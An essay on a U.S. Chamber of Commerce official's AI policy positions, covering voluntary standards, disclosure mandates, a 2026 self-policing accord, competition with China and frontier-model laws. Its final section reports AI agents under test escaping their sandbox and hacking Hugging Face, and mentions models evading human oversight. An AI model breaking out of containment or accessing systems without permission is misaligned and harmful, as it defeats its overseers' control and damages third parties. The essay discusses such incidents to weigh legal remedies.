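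The proposal could make following a voluntary standard riskier. It warns companies against altering AI outputs to comply with laws like Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer that adjusted its model to reduce bias, as the AI RMF encourages, might worry about being accused of distorting its outputs. NetChoice, a technology trade group, welcomed the use of existing law but asked the FTC to protect companies that add safety guardrails in good faith.

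### The case for mandatory disclosure

Singh agreed with Crenshaw that a single rule wouldn't suit every use of AI. For software that ranks job applicants, one sensible test of fairness is whether it recommends different groups at similar rates. That would be a bad test for software that looks for breast cancer, because women get the disease far more often than men. It is more important for that software to be equally accurate for everyone. This difference is a good argument for flexible standards.

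But Singh wanted the government to make companies disclose how they buy, build and use AI and how their systems behave. She told the subcommittee that even companies trying to regulate themselves didn't know what "good" looked like. They were reluctant to publish test results because they couldn't tell how their competitors would compare.

Suppose the vendor in the hiring example publishes its 12-point gap between men and women. Customers may conclude that its software is unusually biased, even if every competitor's is worse. Each vendor would learn something if they all published, but none wants to go first. A mandate solves this by making them all publish at once, and regulators can then use the results to set realistic standards. Singh's company stood to gain from such a mandate, since it sells tools for producing these reports, but the argument holds regardless. Crenshaw's voluntary approach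 offers no obvious way to solve this problem.

Charles Isbell, then dean of computing at Georgia Tech, saw a similar problem in security. He said researchers had developed ways to protect the data in AI systems, but companies hadn't adopted many of them, largely because they lacked incentives. He thought pressure could come from the market or from policy.

Representative Don Beyer of Virginia asked Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on the framework, whether it was "naive to think that we can make this voluntary indefinitely". Tabassi replied that companies would use the framework if they found it valuable, and that helping to write it would make them more committed to it. She added that NIST doesn't regulate. She didn't say what should happen if companies didn't adopt the framework. Beyer said the question would eventually come back to Congress.

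The Chamber has continued to support voluntary standards. It called itself a "staunch supporter" of the AI RMF in comments to the Commerce Department (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2023). In *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV*, a letter Crenshaw didn't sign, Richards (2025) praised NIST's plan for a voluntary standard on testing AI.

### Do companies keep their promises?

Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the companies that use the AI RMF. An anonymous website, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, says that 78% of large enterprises using AI cite it, while Longterm Wiki's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* estimates adoption at 40% to 60% of the Fortune 500. Neither provides a survey to support its figure. "Adoption" could also mean anything from testing every system to mentioning NIST in a policy document.

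The evidence on promises by AI developers is better. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was a little over half, though OpenAI got 83%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so a company with good security would score badly if it hadn't disclosed its practices. Low scores are therefore weak evidence that companies broke their promises, but they do strongly suggest that outsiders often can't check.

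The current test is the accord that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them and a board committee review the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text also states that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

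The accord had no deadlines at first. On December 3 the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

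These promises are more specific than a general statement of support for the AI RMF. It should be easy to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but harder to tell whether the audits are any good. Each company has until a month after its auditor arrives to settle its internal standards, so the auditor may at first have little to check against. As Stan notes, there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The reports go to the company's own board, and the announced terms don't require anyone to publish them. If they stay private, the public still won't know what good practice looks like.

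The companies were also already taking some of the steps or had promised to, as Rugaber and colleagues point out, so meeting the deadlines wouldn't necessarily show that the accord had changed much. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the country should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents involving AI models. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

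The accord could also test Crenshaw's point about enforcement. Ferguson, the FTC chair, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. If a company told customers that an independent auditor had checked its safety controls when none had, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case. If a company missed a deadline it had agreed with the White House, the case would be weaker, because the FTC would need to show that the promise had misled customers. Neither Crenshaw nor the Chamber appears to have commented publicly on the accord.

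## How does he weigh safety concerns against competition with China?

Crenshaw usually argues that safety supports competitiveness, because people use AI that they trust, and a country that uses AI widely is more likely to lead in it. He says much less about what to do when a safety measure would slow American companies down.

### The China argument

His argument about China has three premises and a conclusion:

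- The country that leads in AI will set the world's standards for it.
- China doesn't share democratic values.
- Heavy regulation slows American companies.
- Therefore, the United States should regulate sparingly.

Crenshaw hasn't laid it out this way himself, but each part appears in his statements. At the September 2022 hearing, he said the country was in "a race we must win" and couldn't let "those who do not share our democratic values" set the standard for the world, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Five days later, he responded to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of protections. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Blueprint Could Handcuff America's Ability to Compete on the Global Stage* (2022), he warned that turning some of the White House's recommendations into rules could make it harder for the country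 to compete. For example, he thought the Blueprint's definition of "automated systems" was broad enough to cover basic computing.

In a May 2025 statement from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw put the conclusion more strongly, calling for "freedom and innovation, not heavy-handed regulation". The statement doesn't mention trust or safety, although in 2022 he had talked about trust almost as much as the race with China. But it was a one-paragraph response to Senator Cruz, so the omission is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

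### Testing the premises

Leading in AI helps a country shape standards. Foreign companies that build on American models adopt the developers' choices about privacy, security and what a model should refuse to do. But many technical standards come from international committees, where participation matters. Crenshaw told the House subcommittee that America's competitors were "trying to pack those bodies" and asked for more American participation. The United States could send more people to these committees no matter how strictly it regulated AI at home.

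Leading in AI isn't enough to set the rules for it, because governments can also regulate products that their own companies didn't invent. The European Union has few leading AI developers, but its AI Act applies to American models sold there. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Crenshaw's colleague Michael Richards asked the White House to study foreign rules that depend on a model's size or computing power, because they fall disproportionately on American companies.

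Crenshaw is right that China's government doesn't share democratic values, and this is a good reason to care which country leads in AI. But it is little help in deciding how strictly the United States should regulate. Someone who worries about Chinese surveillance might want stronger civil rights protections in American AI, to make the difference between the two countries clear.

China also regulates AI, in some ways more heavily than the United States. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Their systems must also respect "core socialist values". Much of this is censorship, which no democracy should copy, and the 2023 rules don't cover AI that companies develop but don't offer to the public. Still, DeepSeek and Alibaba have built strong models under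 these rules, so binding requirements before release don't necessarily stop a country from competing.

A shortage of computing power seems to hold Chinese developers back more. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage to American export controls on advanced chips and to limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that the United States leads in developing the most capable models.

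There is little evidence that regulation has slowed the leading American developers. Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls California's SB 53 the nation's first law regulating frontier developers. The law took effect in January 2026, and there is no obvious sign that it has delayed a model. But SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, so this doesn't show that stricter rules would be harmless. Regulators can cause delays, as in 2024, when Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after Ireland's privacy regulator asked it to hold off on training on Europeans' public posts.

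Crenshaw's argument is stronger if the race is about using AI rather than inventing it. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI throughout the economy, and Brookings notes that China isn't simply trying to outspend the United States on the most powerful models. In that race, a law that makes hospitals and shops hesitate to use AI could matter more than one that applies to a few frontier developers. But even the Chamber's own cost estimates for such laws are small next to the American economy.

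The United States can also compete with China without regulating less. In 2022, Crenshaw asked for more research funding, better science education, shared computing for startups and immigration changes to keep foreign graduates in the country. Export controls probably do more to slow China than any of these, but the Chamber is cautious about them. Richards supported controls that are "narrowly scoped" to national security and don't put American businesses at an unnecessary disadvantage, so the Chamber evidently weighs beating China against its members' sales.

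### Trust as a competitive advantage

In his 2022 written testimony, Crenshaw argued that without trust, AI innovation "will never reach its full potential" or enable the United States to compete. For example, a hospital won't buy diagnostic software that its doctors refuse to use, and a developer with fewer customers has less money to improve its product. Safety measures that earn trust can therefore help the country compete.

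This makes safety partly a way to get AI adopted. Crenshaw wrote that the challenges of AI should be addressed "so that concerns over its risks do not dampen innovation", which treats the public's concerns as part of the problem. He also has other reasons to care about safety. He said that AI should develop in line with "basic values and ethics", and that the country must protect civil rights, though in a way that still lets it compete.

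One way to build trust is to persuade people that AI is safer than they think. Crenshaw cited a Chamber poll in which people who understood AI better tended to trust it more, and concluded that education was one of the keys to acceptance. The poll doesn't show that education causes trust, because people who already like technology may learn more about it. Knowing a lot about AI can also make people more afraid of it. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, and Fortune (2026) reported that his message spread further than earlier warnings.

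Trust and speed can also conflict. A developer that spent two months testing a new model for a rare but dangerous fault would bear all the losses from the delay, and a competitor might release first. If the developer skipped the tests and the fault caused a disaster, people might stop trusting every company's AI. Each developer therefore has a reason to test less than would be good for the industry.

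A rule requiring everyone to test would solve this problem among American companies. It wouldn't bind their Chinese competitors, so the China argument has real force here. But the argument depends on how close the race is, because a two-month delay matters much less to a country with a comfortable lead than to one barely ahead. Crenshaw doesn't say how much delay he would accept for a given reduction in risk.

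### Which harms does he address?

Crenshaw would turn first to existing law to address bias, fraud and harm to children. He also told the House subcommittee that AI could do harm in the hands of America's adversaries, but he didn't go into detail.

Crenshaw has been most active on deepfakes. In *C TEC Take It Down Support* (2025), he urged a House committee to approve the TAKE IT DOWN Act. After both chambers passed it, he said it set "a balanced precedent for AI regulation" (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Advancement of TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2025).

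The Chamber has also supported one kind of safety testing that existing law may obstruct. To find out whether a model will produce sexual images of children, testers may have to try to make it do so, and creating those images is a crime. Richards asked for a narrow exemption for tests meant to prevent child exploitation.

Crenshaw rarely discusses models that could help a novice make a biological weapon, or models that escape their developers' control. Experts advising California wrote in 2025 that evidence for both concerns had grown, according to a California State Senate press release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) gives fraud as its example of an AI-related harm and mentions neither concern. Most of the cases he does discuss involve someone using AI to hurt an identifiable victim, so existing law can hold a person or company responsible.

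At the 2022 hearing, Representative Brad Sherman of California raised the risk of losing control of AI. He compared the arrival of advanced AI to the Neanderthals' first meeting with modern humans, which "did not work out well for Neanderthal", and asked whether anyone was researching how to build useful computers without self-awareness, ambition or a survival instinct. Elham Tabassi of NIST said she wasn't aware of any such work at her laboratory. Charles Isbell of Georgia Tech said he knew of no large research program to prevent general intelligence, and that researchers worked in "simpler terms around preventing harm".

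Sherman asked all the witnesses the question, but the transcript has no reply from Crenshaw or Navrina Singh. Crenshaw's silence isn't evidence of what he thinks, because each representative had only five minutes and a question about technical research naturally went to the technical experts.

### Laws on frontier models

Crenshaw doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the main proposals for regulating frontier models: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Great American AI Act and FRONTIER Act in Congress. He also doesn't appear to have commented on the other federal bills of late 2026, though statements that recent would be easy to miss. His colleagues and other business groups have said more.

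SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. In August 2024, Tom Quaadman of C_TEC asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, in a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024). He called its requirements "premature", as Crenshaw had called prescriptive regulation two years earlier. His best point was that anyone can download and modify open-source models, so a developer may be unable to meet safety duties for copies it no longer controls. This is a real problem for regulators, but the same lack of control would make a dangerous open-source model hard to recall. Newsom vetoed the bill.

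SB 53, which passed the next year, is milder. According to the California State Assembly, Anthropic supported it, while the California Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the U.S. Chamber, opposed it unless amended. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also let developers leave risk assessments of models they use internally out of their public disclosures, though the state still receives confidential summaries.

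New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act with something nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She signed the act that December. Two of the largest states were therefore moving toward a common approach to frontier developers without Congress, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws.

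Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) says the act would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would have to cover risks from models used only inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues, says the draft also requires outside audits.

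The draft would preempt state laws on developing AI models for three years but leave alone state laws on using them. This is almost the reverse of what Crenshaw wants, because Congress would regulate the technology while states could still regulate its uses, including in ways that small businesses find burdensome. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the draft should help advance the debate over national rules. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July.

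The Chamber's most recent statement about frontier systems is *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026), testimony that Jeff Tomkowitz of C_TEC gave to the New York City Council in October 2026. Crenshaw didn't sign it. Tomkowitz said the council's bills could cover routine software that doesn't pose the same risks as "frontier or high-impact AI systems". With that phrase, he accepted that a system's capability can make it riskier. But he kept the use-based approach, asking the council to regulate "clearly defined high-risk uses".

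One of the bills would require an outside party to validate AI systems before anyone could sell or deploy them. Tomkowitz objected that this could work as an approval system for low-risk products. He wanted the council to limit the duties to high-risk applications and require assessments and documentation instead of approval. He supported transparency about AI incidents, as long as companies have time to check the facts. He also supported protecting workers who report public safety concerns in good faith, but opposed paying whistleblowers bounties.

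### When the model itself causes the harm

The most serious problem for an approach based on uses is that some risks come from what a model does before anyone deploys it. In 2026, models under test entered real outside systems several times. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Fortune noted that the hack would be considered a crime if a human had done it, and connected the incident to record public anxiety about AI.

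No customer had misused the agents. A comparable case would be a driverless prototype that leaves the track during a carmaker's own test and hits someone's house, with no driver to blame. This comparison fits better than the one NetChoice (2025), the technology trade group, made when it argued against the RAISE Act that nobody holds a carmaker liable when a driver speeds.

The China argument is also weaker when the danger is that a developer can't control its model, since such a model threatens Americans even if an American company built it. Beall (2025) told a House committee that America is in two races, one with China for commercial dominance and another of "humanity against time and our own creation". Crenshaw could answer that if America slowed down alone, the same danger would come from a Chinese developer, perhaps a less careful one. This is a reasonable objection to an American pause,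 but not to a rule that developers must contain their tests.

He could also reply that existing law covers these incidents. *Adam Thierer Testimony* lists product-defect law, recalls and common-law remedies among the ways to deal with harm from AI. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, arguing that a careful developer would have isolated the test better, without having to prove that anyone meant to break in. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would be harder to use, because it punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Prosecutors would have a fairly ordinary case if an employee ordered the break-in, but if the agents did it against their instructions, they might be unable to show that any human intended it.

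Product-defect law is also better suited to a model on sale than to one still being tested, and courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. More fundamentally, a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the threat of a lawsuit works only if the developer can afford to pay. A company facing damages far greater than its total worth has little extra reason to prevent an even larger disaster.

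Crenshaw's best option is to treat testing as a use of AI, which makes the developer the deployer as well. Giving an agent with hacking skills a possible route to the internet is then a high-risk use, even without a customer. Congress could fill gaps in negligence and computer-crime law with a targeted law, as it did for deepfakes. The new law could require developers to isolate dangerous tests and report escapes promptly. Isolating a test should cost little compared with training a frontier model, so China would gain little from such a rule. The rule could also prevent incidents that reduce people's trust in AI.

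This reply requires Crenshaw to accept binding duties that developers must meet before they release a model. It also works only for dangers that developers know they need to contain. A model might behave well in every test and cause harm only after release, when thousands of businesses rely on it. An outside audit before release might catch some of these faults, but the developer could still release the model unless the auditor had the power to stop it.
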